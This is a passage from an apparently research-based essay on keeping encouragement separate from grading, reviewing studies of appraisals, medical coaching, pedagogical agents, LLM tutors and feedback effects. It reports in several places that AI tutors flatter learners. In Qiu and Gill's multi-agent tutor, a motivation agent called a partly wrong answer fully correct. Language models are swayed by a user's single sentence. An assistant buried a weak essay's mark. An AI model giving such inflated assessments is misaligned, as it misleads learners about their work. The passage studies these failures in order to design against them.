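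Beginners may not want that much say. In a study by Hillery and Wexley (1974), which Sanders and Peay also cite, trainees preferred "tell and sell" and were dissatisfied with a more participative interview. A student who doesn't yet know what counts as evidence might be similarly dissatisfied with an assistant that answers every question with another question. Hillery and Wexley also found that discussing strong points before weak ones made no difference, which is a small reason to doubt that opening with compliments does much.

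By 1974, according to Sanders and Peay, virtually every writer in the field wanted employers to handle pay and development separately. One reason given in their survey is that pay decisions need information such as a ranking of employees, which doesn't tell anyone how to improve. A later article, *Whither Performance Appraisal*, went further and called the roles of counsellor and judge "inherently incompatible".

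Employees were less convinced that appraisals and pay should be discussed separately. General Electric commissioned another study in 1979, which collected over 2,000 questionnaires from managers and their staff at nine sites. *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal* (Resnick and Mohrman, 1981) reports that only one site tied appraisals directly to salary, but people at all nine linked the two. Although company procedures called for separate discussions, 87% of employees wanted the appraisal to include at least some discussion of pay. About 68% of employees thought that communicating pay decisions should be a major purpose of the appraisal, compared with 49% of managers, and 30% of managers thought it shouldn't be a purpose at all.

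So the people the separation was meant to protect mostly didn't want it, at least in that form, possibly because a manager who talks only about development still has an opinion about your pay, and you may spend the meeting trying to guess it. An assistant that encourages a student but refuses to discuss the mark could leave the student guessing in the same way.

In a field test published in 2002, one group of employees received development and evaluation at different times and from different people, while a control group carried on as before. The separation had no effect on employees' attitudes, but those in the separated group said they were less likely to use development in the future. Perhaps a development meeting seems optional once it has no bearing on the evaluation. The test measured attitudes and intentions, so it doesn't show whether separation makes people more candid, ratings more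 accurate or work better. It also can't show the effect of separating the jobs only by time or only by person, because the employer did both together.

### Separate mentors and judges in medical training

Trainee doctors have to show someone their weaknesses to improve, but the hospital training them also has to decide whether they are safe to practise. *Guidelines* (Kogan, Hatala and colleagues, 2017), a set of recommendations on observing trainee doctors with patients, describes a solution that Michael Gordon had proposed two decades earlier. In one system, the doctors who work alongside trainees give them feedback and guidance. A second system screens for trainees who fall below a minimum standard and refers them to a professional standards committee, which assesses them further and makes the decision. Competent trainees would therefore mostly experience the first system.

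Kogan and colleagues call their advice on this conflict "tentative", meaning that it rests on limited evidence and their own agreement. They have somewhat better evidence that being graded changes how trainees behave. In one interview study, trainees said they altered their clinical style to please the observer because they assumed they were being graded. In another, trainees said they worked more naturally when the conversation about the observation stayed between them and the observer. If so, an observer who also grades may not see how trainees usually work, which makes candour matter for accuracy too. However, both studies relied on trainees' own accounts.

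*How We Built Workplace Based Assessment-for-Learning in Irish GP Training* (Hanley, McSwiney and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar national system, in which each trainee's main mentor is the family doctor who supervises them day to day. An educational supervisor, who works elsewhere, follows the trainee's progress, and a committee makes every high-stakes decision. Some of the supervising doctors sit on the committee but take no part in decisions about their own trainees.

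Trainees record short pieces of feedback on their work and a judgement of how much supervision they needed. Each entry has a statement above it that it relates to one case at one time and isn't an overall judgement of competence. The committee looks for a pattern across many entries.

The roles are less separate than this suggests. The trainee, mentor, educational supervisor and committee all use the same dashboard of entries, so anything a trainee records for the mentor is also evidence for the committee. Educational supervisors hold supportive one-to-one reviews with trainees twice a year and also make up most of the committees' membership, so a trainee may confide in someone who helps decide their future.

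Six months into full implementation, trainees had averaged 19, 22 or 30 entries, depending on their year. Hanley and colleagues take this as a sign that trainees are happy with the system, but the entries are compulsory, the averages are still below what the committees will need, and there was no comparison group. A better test of candour would be whether trainees record the cases where they needed a lot of help as readily as the ones that went well.

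At the University of Virginia, coaches see medical students' assessments but don't grade the students. *You can have both* (Parsons, Kon and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme in which a coach works with a group of about six students throughout their training. Coaches observe the students, give them feedback, and go through their results and recordings of their clinical exams with them. Other staff complete the clinical assessments, and a committee decides whether students are ready for advanced work. The coach can therefore base advice on real results without having to pretend there is no verdict. That pretence was the weakness of a development meeting that left out pay.

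Separating coaching from assessment depends on students believing that the two are separate. Parsons and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Sawatsky and colleagues, which says that learners "tend to view all observation as assessment" and suspect that anything they do could affect their permanent record. If that's right, telling learners that a conversation is only for their benefit won't make them candid. This could mean that the separation has to be real and that learners need time to see that what they tell a coach won't be used against them, though some people would conclude instead that separation is pointless. The programme that Parsons and colleagues describe relies on trust built over years with the same coach, but they don't test it, so it's unclear whether that trust is enough.

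### Keeping some feedback off the record

Programmes often lack the resources for two complete sets of assessments. In *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?*, Ryan, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss "dual purposing", in which an assessment first guides the learner and later counts towards a decision. They distinguish an assessment's purpose from its stakes, meaning its consequences for the learner's progress. Feedback on one consultation might be meant to help the learner and carry low stakes on the day, but become part of a high-stakes decision when a committee combines it with fifty others.

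Using many small assessments makes each one less threatening and the final decision less dependent on one observer or one bad day. But every assessment still counts toward that decision, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that learners tend to see all assessment as judgement, whatever its stated purpose.

Ryan and colleagues suggest having some "ultra-low-stakes" assessments, which the learner chooses to use only for development and which decision-makers normally don't see. This is separation by record, and they acknowledge its dangers. Where there is little trust, learners and supervisors could use it to hide serious problems, including risks to patients. If programme staff never learn of a pattern of weakness, they can't offer extra help or protect the public. If they do open the private record for safety reasons, learners who didn't know this could happen may feel betrayed. The rules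 about who can see what, and when, therefore have to be clear from the start.

Supervisors sometimes create a private record when there is no official one. In *Multiple-role mentoring* (Meeuwissen, Stalmeijer and Govaerts, 2019), a Dutch doctor who both coached and assessed a medical student recalled giving him negative comments in person but leaving them out of his file, because "it might haunt you". This kept the criticism from the people deciding on his progress, whereas the buried score keeps it from the learner.

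### When one person does both jobs

The doctor who kept criticism out of the file was in the minority among the 12 whom Meeuwissen and colleagues interviewed at Maastricht University. Each of them coached medical students and also advised an independent committee on the students' progress. Researchers had warned against combining these roles because learners might hide their weaknesses, constant checking might make them anxious, and mentors might not want to fail someone whose success they had invested in.

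Ten of the 12 mentors still saw the combined role as an advantage. Five mostly asked questions and let students set their own goals, and the other five mostly checked whether students were meeting the requirements. Both groups treated assessment as part of coaching, because a mentor and student can look at a poor result together and decide what to do about it. One mentor said that judging students was already a way of coaching them.

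Only the two mentors who told students what to do and distrusted the assessment system felt a conflict. They preferred to judge students on work they had seen themselves. One was so uncomfortable with assessing that they once let the student decide the advice to the committee.

This is good evidence that one person can do both jobs without feeling torn, but the Maastricht mentors had a lot of help. They worked from other people's assessments, with detailed standards and scoring rubrics, and the committee made the final decision, so their role was closer to writing a reference than setting a grade. The study is also small, 17 of the 29 invited mentors didn't take part, and students weren't asked whether they had held anything back. Students might tell a mentor very little even if the mentor is comfortable with both roles.

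Learners sometimes object to having separate coaches and assessors. In *Are we generating more assessments without added value?* (Burm, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2020), eight staff members who weren't surgeons assessed 27 first-year surgical trainees at Western University in Canada. The trainees practised stitching with keyhole instruments in a training box. After an hour's training, the assessors filled in a checklist and wrote comments. The results didn't count towards any grade.

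In group discussions afterwards, a few trainees said the experience had motivated them, and one valued having an objective observer, but trainees more often questioned its usefulness. They wanted someone who could break the task down, show them how to move their hands and suggest how to improve. One called assessment without useful feedback "useless", and another said the assessors could explain only how to score better on the checklist.

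Burm and colleagues conclude that it may be too simple to think institutions can separate assessing from coaching. But the separate assessors in their study were much less skilled than the surgeons who normally taught the trainees. The trainees knew this, and their complaints were largely about expertise. Some said they didn't need to know the person giving feedback, as long as that person had done the procedure many times. The study therefore shows that learners dislike scores from people who can't help them improve, but it is much weaker evidence about separate assessors who are experts. One trainee also felt they had to "perform as you would on an examination", which hints that removing the stakes doesn't remove the feeling of being judged.

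People have made opposite predictions about whether a coaching relationship makes assessments worse. A coach might become too attached to be honest, but a supervisor who hardly knows a trainee might also be reluctant to criticise them, and write something polite and vague instead. *The influence of clinical coaching teams* (Singh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) compared 174 written assessments by 29 emergency doctors at the University of Ottawa. Each doctor contributed three assessments of trainees they were coaching and three of trainees they weren't. Coaching pairs typically worked four to six shifts a month together for two to three months.

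Three other doctors rated the quality of the assessments from 0 to 5, using a measure designed for short comments on trainees' work. Assessments from coaching relationships averaged 3.63 and the others 3.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Who wrote the assessment mattered much more, accounting for 26% of the variation in quality. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true effect of coaching between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 0.4. So coaching probably didn't make the comments much worse, and may not have made them better.

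However, the ratings measured how useful the comments were, not whether the judgements were right. A coach could write specific, helpful comments and still rate the trainee too highly, just as an assistant can give an essay detailed suggestions and an inflated 8. To check the judgements, the researchers would have needed an independent judgement of the same work. The study also couldn't cover anything the doctors said but didn't write down.

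Since the choice of assessor matters so much, training assessors may help more than separating them from learners. Kogan and colleagues cite a study in which doctors took an eight-hour course, where they learned a common standard and practised with actors playing patients and trainees. Eight months later they were modestly less lenient and more accurate. For an assistant, the closest equivalent is a clear rubric with examples that careful markers have already scored.

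### What carries over to software

An assistant that a student uses privately can't fail them or refuse them a pay rise. Much of the case for separating coaches from assessors rests on that kind of power, so it may not apply here. It does apply if the assistant's records reach a teacher or an employer. A student whose school can read the conversations may be as careful as an Irish trainee with a shared dashboard about admitting that they couldn't find any evidence. A designer should find out who will see the records before deciding how much separation the assistant needs.

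Criticism may still hurt when the assessor has no power over the person being assessed. It discouraged the children in Kamins and Dweck's experiments, even though they had nothing at stake. A student might tell a private assistant more than they would tell a teacher, and still be upset enough by a score of 4 to give up on the essay.

Accuracy is a stronger reason for separation in software. Human judges may go easy on learners because they know them and can see what a bad report would do to them. A language model can be influenced without months of acquaintance, by a single sentence from the user in Sharma and colleagues' tests and by a saved note in Liang and colleagues'. Keeping the student's feelings from the assistant that marks the work therefore protects the accuracy of the mark, whereas in medicine separation protects the trainee by keeping the coach's conversations from the judge.

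Virginia's arrangement is a useful model for AI assistants because the coach receives assessments but doesn't grade. One part of an assistant could mark the essay using only the essay itself and the rubric, while the part that encourages the student could read the score and the reasons for it. The student could then admit to being stuck and get help without the admission affecting the mark.

Separating the two roles is also much cheaper in software. A hospital needs another doctor, whereas a designer needs only to run a model again, and the second run can be as capable as the first. That removes the surgical trainees' main complaint, that their assessors lacked expertise. The trainees also wanted help with improving, and users will need that however the designer divides the work. A student who gets a 4 from a separate marker, for example, will need another part of the assistant to help them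 find better evidence.

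## One tutoring agent or two

An assistant that marks an essay in one step and helps the student in another can still show the student a single character, which gets the mark from a hidden grader. It can also show two characters, a marker and a coach. Researchers tested a similar choice in the early 2000s with pedagogical agents, animated on-screen characters that help people learn.

### An expert, a motivator and a mentor

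*Simulating Instructional Roles through Pedagogical Agents* (Baylor and Kim, 2005) compared three male characters in a program that taught university students to plan lessons.

The Expert looked like a professor in his forties. He spoke formally and in a monotone, showed no emotion, used his hands only to point, and gave information. When students had to design a test, for example, he explained that it should match the goals they had set earlier and listed some possible formats.

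The Motivator looked like a casually dressed student in his twenties, with expressive gestures and an enthusiastic voice. He didn't seem to know much about the subject and sometimes showed that he was struggling too. For the same task, he said it didn't look easy, offered a simple example, and added "I bet you can figure out how to create a good test".

The Mentor's script combined the Expert's information with the Motivator's encouragement. He looked older than the Motivator but less formal than the Expert, gestured like the Motivator, and had a calm, friendly voice.

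"I bet you can" is a prediction about the student, not a judgment of any plan they have written. The Motivator was therefore more like the coach a designer might want than the assistant that called a weak essay persuasive.

In the first experiment, 78 students each listened to one character for about ten minutes and could not reply. They rated the Expert the most credible, at 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for the Mentor and 3.10 for the Motivator. They also rated him the least engaging, at 2.74, compared with 3.66 for the Mentor and 3.75 for the Motivator. A cheerful coach might be less convincing when the mark is low, which is one reason to let somebody else deliver the mark. But the characters also differed in age, clothes and voice, so the ratings don't show that encouragement itself lowers credibility.

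The second experiment measured learning in 71 trainee teachers. Each spent about 90 minutes working with one of the characters on a lesson plan for a 13-year-old struggling with supply and demand. They could ask for advice at every stage, and over 90% asked for all of it. Before and after the session, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that they could write a lesson plan. They also wrote a new plan, for a class on multiplying fractions, which a researcher scored from 1 to 5 without knowing which character the teacher had worked with.

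| | Expert | Motivator | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 3.03 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Confidence after | 3.06 | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| Score for the new lesson plan | 2.85 | 2.54 | 3.15 |

Baylor and Kim concluded that the Motivator raised confidence but not learning, the Expert helped with learning, and the Mentor did best overall. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence is fairly weak. Confidence rose more with the Motivator and the Mentor than with the Expert, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). All three groups ended up about equally confident, and those two had started lower, so part of their gain may be a drift back towards the average.

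Baylor and Kim report that students who worked with the Mentor outscored the other two groups on the lesson plans by half a standard deviation. Students who had the Expert or the Mentor outscored those who had the Motivator by 0.44 standard deviations. Baylor and Kim describe both differences as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives p values of about 0.1. The Mentor's lead over the Expert, the best measure of what encouragement adds to information, was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with 20 and 29 students in the two groups.

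The Motivator also seemed to lose some of his appeal in the longer session. Baylor and Kim suspect that students became disillusioned when they realised he would offer only encouragement.

### The split-persona effect

*The pedagogical agent split-persona effect* (Baylor and Ebbers, 2003) reports a separate experiment comparing a Mentor with an Expert and a Motivator who appeared together. Students learned significantly more from the pair and thought the agents more valuable. Baylor and Ebbers called this the split-persona effect.

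The results of the two experiments are compatible. Baylor and Kim showed each student a single character, and the Mentor did best of the three. Baylor and Ebbers compared the Mentor with two characters who shared its work, and the pair did better. Someone who can show only one character should probably choose the Mentor, but the pair might work better if there is room for two.

How much better is unclear, because the abstract gives no sample size or effect size and doesn't describe the test of learning. Baylor and Ebbers also presented what appears to be the same experiment in *Evidence that multiple agents facilitate greater learning*, and Baylor's *The split-persona effect with pedagogical agents*, also from 2003, gives a third account. The three papers probably report one finding rather than three independent ones.

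Even if the effect is real, it shows at most that students learn more when advice and encouragement come from different characters. It is not direct evidence for separating encouragement from assessment. The Expert gave students scripted information about how to plan lessons and never judged what they had written, so the experiment can't show whether a second character makes marks more accurate or easier to understand.

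The second character may also have helped for reasons unrelated to separation. With two faces and two voices, the change of speaker may hold students' attention or signal what kind of remark is coming. A change of voice alone might be enough to help. In a more recent experiment on narrated lessons, people remembered more when different AI voices covered different subtopics than when one voice covered everything, though none of the voices was meant to encourage them.

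A better test would compare the Expert and Motivator with two characters who each give both information and encouragement. If students learned equally well from either pair, the benefit would come from having company, or just from variety. A third group could have one character who gave the information and then, in a separate message, the encouragement. That would show whether students need a second character or only a clear break between information and encouragement.

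### The search for replications

More than twenty years later, there doesn't seem to be a clean replication. Some studies look like replications but test something else. Martin, Azevedo and colleagues (2016) had 165 college students learn about the circulatory system with MetaTutor, a tutoring system with four agents. Students who received the agents' prompts and feedback learned more than a control group who didn't, but one agent might have given that help just as well as four.

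*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 10 measured how much people learned, and only one met the review's standard for showing that learning lasted or carried over to new material. One system it discusses, Ruffle&Riley, uses two agents to work through a lesson script. Students were more engaged with it than with reading, but didn't learn significantly more in the short term. This comparison doesn't test two agents against one, but it is a reason not to treat livelier conversation as evidence of learning.

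The closest modern test is *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, by Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026). They gave 315 people two school-level mathematics problems. Everyone except a control group had a five-minute lesson after each problem. In the lessons, one group worked with Bob, a tutor built on GPT-5.2 that gave hints, feedback and encouragement. Another group worked with two simulated classmates, Alice, who often made arithmetic mistakes, and Charlie, who sometimes misunderstood the concepts. A third group worked with all three. Everyone then played Tetris for a minute and solved two similar problems without help.

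| Help during the lesson | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Classmates only | about 48% |
| Tutor only | about 59% |
| Tutor and classmates | about 65% |

The tutor clearly helped. The extra six points from adding classmates could be chance (p = 0.31), and by a rough calculation their true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17. Kumar and colleagues had planned for about 600 usable participants, but nearly half of the people they recruited failed checks meant to catch bots and inattentive workers. The experiment also doesn't separate encouragement from correction, because Bob did both, while the classmates supplied mistakes to learn from. It tests adding more agents to a Mentor, so it neither confirms nor refutes the split-persona effect.

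### Tutors that respond to feelings

Other researchers kept one character and tried to make it better at both jobs. The program AutoTutor teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation, and points out students' misconceptions. An emotion-sensitive version looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation and in the student's posture and face, then adjusted its words, voice and on-screen expression.

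D'Mello, Lehman and Sullins compared this version with an AutoTutor that didn't respond to emotions. The emotion-sensitive tutor improved learning, especially deeper understanding, for students who started with little knowledge of the subject. Beginners are perhaps the most likely to take confusion as a sign that they should give up, so they may have the most to gain from a tutor that detects it.

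According to The Hechinger Report, when AutoTutor encouraged students, it always blamed their feelings on the material and never on them. A bored student might hear that the topic can be dull, and a confused one that "some of this material can be confusing", followed by a promise that they will get it if they keep going. This is validation, except for the promise, which no tutor can be sure of keeping. AutoTutor also shows that a single character can correct students and reassure them without praising their work. The experiment can't show whether two characters would have done better, or whether noticing a student's frustration made AutoTutor's corrections softer.

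Education Week (2009) quotes a researcher on a less gentle tutor, which tells frustrated students "I thought you could handle this" and adds that it will have to think again. The researchers had hoped this would appeal to more sophisticated students, perhaps at college, but it hadn't "panned out" in experiments. This is weak evidence against bluntness in general, because the remark judges the student, like the personal criticism that left children feeling helpless in Kamins and Dweck's experiments. A tutor could be just as blunt about a missing piece of evidence without suggesting that the student can't do the task.

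Ivon Arroyo, Beverly Woolf and their colleagues added learning companions to Wayang, a mathematics tutor. These characters keep students company as they work and respond to how they feel. A central aim of the project was to help students who struggle with mathematics. In research on tutors with on-screen agents, girls and women have generally liked the agents more than boys and men have, although liking an agent isn't the same as learning from it. Agents also seem to help schoolchildren more than university students. A designer who tests an encouraging character on one group therefore can't assume that another will react the same way.

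Encouragement may motivate students less when there is no character on the screen. In *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning*, roughly 110 people took an online assessment meant to guide their learning, with or without an on-screen agent and with or without emotional feedback. The feedback made people more motivated when the agent was present but made no clear difference without it. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in motivation. If the result holds up, encouragement in a plain chat window may do less for students than the older experiments with animated characters suggest.

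*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a study of text conversations with a language-model tutor, also found little immediate benefit. When a student expressed confusion, replies that acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement had no detectable link with whether the student understood better, or was still confused, in their next message. That fits with the Motivator's failure to improve lesson plans. But a student's next message can't show whether they come back to their essay the next day.

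### Language models with divided roles

Language models have made it easier to run several agents at once, and some designers have given one agent the job of motivating the student. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a tutor with four agents. One breaks the problem into steps, another corrects misconceptions, another encourages the student, and the last asks the student to reflect on their own thinking. Each agent drafts a reply, criticises the others' drafts without knowing which agent wrote each one, and revises its own. The agents then vote, and the student sees only the winning reply.

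In one exchange, a simulated beginner had to name the term for height above or below sea level and answered with both "altitude" and "elevation". The expected answer was "elevation". The motivation agent, which had been instructed to stay honest, drafted a reply that called both answers correct and ended with "Great work!" After the other agents criticised the draft, the motivation agent added that "elevation" was more precise, but still told the student "you're absolutely right".

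The agent was supposed to provide emotional support, but it gave a misleading assessment of the answer. The student never saw that assessment, because the agents voted for a reply that asked the student to explain their thinking. Reviewing an encourager's drafts can evidently catch some false praise, but the motivation agent still won about 14% of the votes across the study. When it won, its encouragement replaced the other agents' corrections, because only one reply reaches the student. Baylor's Expert and Motivator both spoke, so neither replaced the other.

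The results can't settle whether real students would learn more from this arrangement, because a language model played all the students. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 1. On science questions, scores fell by 0.04 with a single general-purpose tutor and rose by 0.04 to 0.10 with the four agents, depending on how they voted. On programming problems, the share of students with working code rose by 29 percentage points with the single tutor and by 22 to 30 points with the four agents. Unlike the single tutor, the four agents could also criticise and revise their drafts, so any advantage may come from the extra round of editing. Qiu and Gill treat these outcomes as descriptive and don't claim that voting improves tutoring.

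Other systems use several agents to assess a piece of work from different angles. In *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that comments on designs for apps and websites. In one version, a single model acts as an all-round design expert. In the other, separate agents act as a user-experience designer, a product manager and an engineer, and a coordinator combines their comments. Twenty-four professional designers used each version to improve a design with about 16 planted problems. They fixed an average of 11.1 problems with the three roles and 9.9 with the single expert. Experts who didn't know which version the designers had used rated the finished designs 5.8 and 5.0 out of 7, respectively.

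This is some of the better evidence that dividing roles can improve a piece of work, since every designer tried both versions and the judges didn't know which one had been used. But Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the designs, not what the designers learned. As they acknowledge, the three-role version also had the coordinator to point out conflicts and set priorities, which may explain part of the benefit. None of the roles was meant to encourage the designers, so CritiqueCrew better supports checking an essay's evidence, argument and organisation separately than adding a coach.

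Two assistants don't always help more than one. In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 247 people wrote short essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants that had different specialities. For argumentative essays, one of the two raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. One assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points out of 5 and two improved them by 0.23, a difference that could easily be chance. Essays written with two assistants had fewer ideas in common than essays written with one, though this difference was also uncertain. But people found a single assistant more helpful, and more often felt overwhelmed or confused with two. The experiment scored essays that people wrote with help, so it doesn't show whether anyone became a better writer.

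Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, did measure learning. Their 46 students read six research papers over two weeks and answered questions about them. One group got responses from a single agent, another from three agents representing different academic fields, and a control group got only a fixed reminder to improve their answers. The students took a critical thinking test without any agents before and after the two weeks, and four doctoral students marked the tests against a rubric.

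The agents helped, but students learned about as much from one as from three. Scores rose by 1.18 standard deviations with one agent and 1.28 with three, which was not a significant difference, while the control group's overall score didn't clearly improve. With only 15 students in each agent group, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The groups also differed in more than the number of agents, because the three agents' fields changed with the text while the single agent's stayed the same.

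The students' reactions did differ. Four of the 15 who had three agents complained of nitpicking, compared with none of the 15 who had one, although each agent worked from the same prompt. One student said that all the feedback came in a "Yes, but" format, even when they felt they had covered the point, and that they had lost confidence in their ability to give a complete answer. The difference could still be due to chance, which would produce one this large roughly one time in ten. But the extra agents could plausibly have caused it, since every agent began by evaluating the student's answer, and a student who easily accepts one agent's reservation may feel judged when three agents each have one.

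With several critics, the student with the essay could be told three times that the evidence is thin. CritiqueCrew's coordinator sensibly guards against this by merging the comments before anyone reads them. A coach that joins the conversation after the marker should likewise work from the criticism the student has already received rather than add its own list.

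## Choosing encouragement that does not misstate quality

A coach that speaks after the marker needs to offer encouragement that doesn't contradict the mark. For the student with the essay, the encouragement has to be true of work that earned 4 out of 10, and it should make the student more willing to look for evidence. Psychologists have spent decades studying which remarks help learners, mostly in classrooms, but have paid much less attention to whether the remarks were true.

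### When feedback makes people do worse

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 131 studies. On average, feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a class whose essay marks have a standard deviation of two points, that would raise the average mark by 0.8 points. But about a third of the effects were negative, so people did worse with the feedback than without it in those cases.

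Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, a widely cited review, list how the effect varied with the kind of feedback:

| Feature of the feedback | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for performance on the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Wording meant to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| A serious threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| News of change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
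| Delivery by computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

These figures come from different studies, and the studies that used praise may have differed in other ways too. The 0.34 figure is the effect of feedback that contained something other than praise, such as a correction, so the comparison suggests that praise is a poor substitute for information. Hattie and Timperley take the figures for praise to mean that no praise works better than praise, but the figures don't show that deleting a compliment from a detailed comment would help anyone.

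Pointing out progress seems more useful for encouraging someone honestly, because weak work can still be better than an earlier attempt. If a student's essay earns 4 and the revision earns 6, the assistant can truthfully say that the mark has gone up by two points.

Kluger and DeNisi explained the failures by where feedback directs attention. Feedback can make people think about the details of the task, how hard to try, or themselves. Kluger and DeNisi found that it helped less as attention moved towards the self, and later argued that thinking about yourself uses mental effort that the task needs (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998). On this account, "You're a gifted writer" and "You're a careless writer" do similar damage because both make the student think about what kind of writer they are, while "Your only evidence is an anecdote" keeps them thinking about the essay. The theory fits the averages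 well, but Kluger and DeNisi called it preliminary.

Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels. Task feedback on a student's essay might be "Your only evidence is an anecdote". Process feedback addresses the student's method, as in "Look for a source before you write each paragraph". Self-regulation feedback helps students check their own work, such as by asking whether the last paragraph defends the same claim as the first. Feedback about the self is usually praise, such as "You're a star", and Hattie and Timperley consider it the least effective. Across 11 earlier reviews, praise had an average effect size of 0.14. Hattie and Timperley expect praise of effort or method to be more effective, provided it comes with information about the task.

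Language models don't necessarily cover these levels unprompted. Herklotz and colleagues used the levels to classify GPT-4's comments on the statistics exam. Most comments explained why an answer was right or wrong, but few suggested a learning strategy or a way for students to monitor their own work.

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) reanalyzed the original studies because the earlier average effect of 0.79 came from combining reviews that shared some studies. Across 435 studies, the average effect of feedback was 0.48. Rewards and punishments had an effect of 0.24, and corrections 0.46. Feedback that also helped students monitor their attention, emotions or motivation had an effect of 0.99. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from only 42 effects, and effects were larger in journal articles than in dissertations (0.49 against 0.36),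 which suggests that journals were less likely to publish weak results.

Feedback had a smaller effect on motivation (0.33) than on learning (0.51), and about a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative. Of those negative effects, 86% came from rewards or punishments that carried little information. A designer might therefore worry more about discouraging a student with a bare "4 out of 10" than with a detailed assessment.

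### Putting a mark next to the comments

A grade is information too, but it may stop people from using the rest of their feedback. Butler tested this in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988) with 12 Israeli classes of fifth and sixth graders. The children did a word puzzle and a creative task, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. Two days later, some classes got a one-sentence comment on each task, some got a grade and some got both. The children then did new tasks, got the same kind of feedback, and did a third set that they knew nobody would grade. Butler analysed results for 132 children, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter.

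| Feedback | Creative score of high achievers, first and last session | Creative score of low achievers, first and last session |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 19.4, then 25.0 | 10.3, then 14.3 |
| Grade | 19.7, then 14.9 | 10.3, then 8.5 |
| Grade and comment | 18.7, then 15.0 | 10.1, then 9.2 |

Adding a comment to a grade barely helped. Children who got only comments also stayed interested, rating the last tasks at about 6.5 out of 7, while the other groups' ratings were between 4.4 and 5.0. The grade seems to have distracted children from the comment. Nearly all the children who got only a comment could recall at least part of it, but only 45% of those who also got a grade could. Children who got both also seldom improved in the way the comment had suggested.

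This result doesn't justify never showing marks, though teachers sometimes cite it as a reason to do so. The grades ranked children against their classmates, whereas the student's 4 is a score on a rubric. Butler also assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback, so differences between classes could explain part of the result.

The comments weren't especially honest either. Strong and weak children alike heard "You thought of quite a few correct words", followed by a suggestion such as trying for longer ones. A child who had found hardly any words wasn't told how poorly they had done. The experiment therefore supports giving specific suggestions, but it can't show that children do well after being told accurately that their work is poor.

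*Should You Show the Grade?* (Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias, 2026) reports a more reassuring result about showing marks. The study followed 99 pupils aged 13 to 17 in four history classes in Madrid. They got written comments on four tasks over two months, and each pupil saw grades for part of that time. When grades appeared after a period without them, performance dipped and pupils felt more disappointed and anxious, but both effects had faded by the second task. The change, rather than the grades themselves, apparently upset the pupils, so an assistant that sometimes gives marks and sometimes withholds them may do more harm than one that always gives them.

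But those pupils moved on to a new topic each time. The essay about cars is a draft, and Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias think the evidence against grades is fairly clear for drafts, which students can still revise.

### Grades and praise on an essay draft

*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) reports the experiment closest to the student's situation. In it, 464 students at two American universities wrote a 500-word essay for a psychology course and revised it a week later. Some got detailed comments that seemed to come from the instructor, others got equivalent comments that seemed to come from a computer, and the rest got no detailed comments. Within each group, half saw their grade and half got a sentence of praise.

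The comments made by far the most difference. These are the average scores after revision, out of 100, adjusted for the quality of the first draft:

| Comments | Grade hidden | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Apparently from a computer | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Apparently from the instructor | 82.7 | 79.6 |

Showing students their grade lowered their scores by three points when they thought the instructor had written the comments, and by almost nothing when they thought a computer had. For the weakest quarter of students, a grade they thought came from the instructor lowered scores by about five points, while one they thought came from a computer was associated with a gain of about three. Those groups had only about 20 students each, and by a rough calculation the gain could be chance. It is still a hopeful sign for an assistant that has to tell someone their essay earned 4,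 perhaps because a low mark from a machine feels less like a teacher's opinion of the student.

Praise had a smaller effect, which seemed to depend on whether students saw their grade. Among students who saw it, those who also got praise scored 79.3, compared with 77.7 for those who didn't. Among students who saw no grade, those who got praise scored slightly lower, 79.1 compared with 79.8. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second easily could be. Lipnevich and Smith conclude that detailed comments work best without grades or praise, but their results are stronger evidence against grades than against praise. Praise seems to help a little if a student is going to see a low grade anyway.

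The praise in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment wasn't always true. They matched it to the grade, from "an excellent start" down to "a good start". Everyone with 69 or less got "a good start", including students whose essays had earned an F. The experiment doesn't show whether a truthful sentence, such as one about the essay's clear opening, would have softened the effect of the grade equally well.

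An earlier experiment by Butler, *Task involving and ego involving properties of evaluation* (1987), is less favourable to praise. It compared individual comments, grades, standard praise and no feedback. Comments again led to the most interest and the best performance, while praise, much like grades, led children to explain their results by their own ability. According to Lipnevich and Smith, the praised children also thought they had been the most successful, though they had done significantly worse than the children who got comments. Their mistake resembles that of the student who reads a buried 4 and thinks the essay is almost finished.

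### Criticism between compliments

Managers and teachers often learn to put criticism between two compliments, a method known as the feedback sandwich. The reply that buried the essay's mark followed the same structure.

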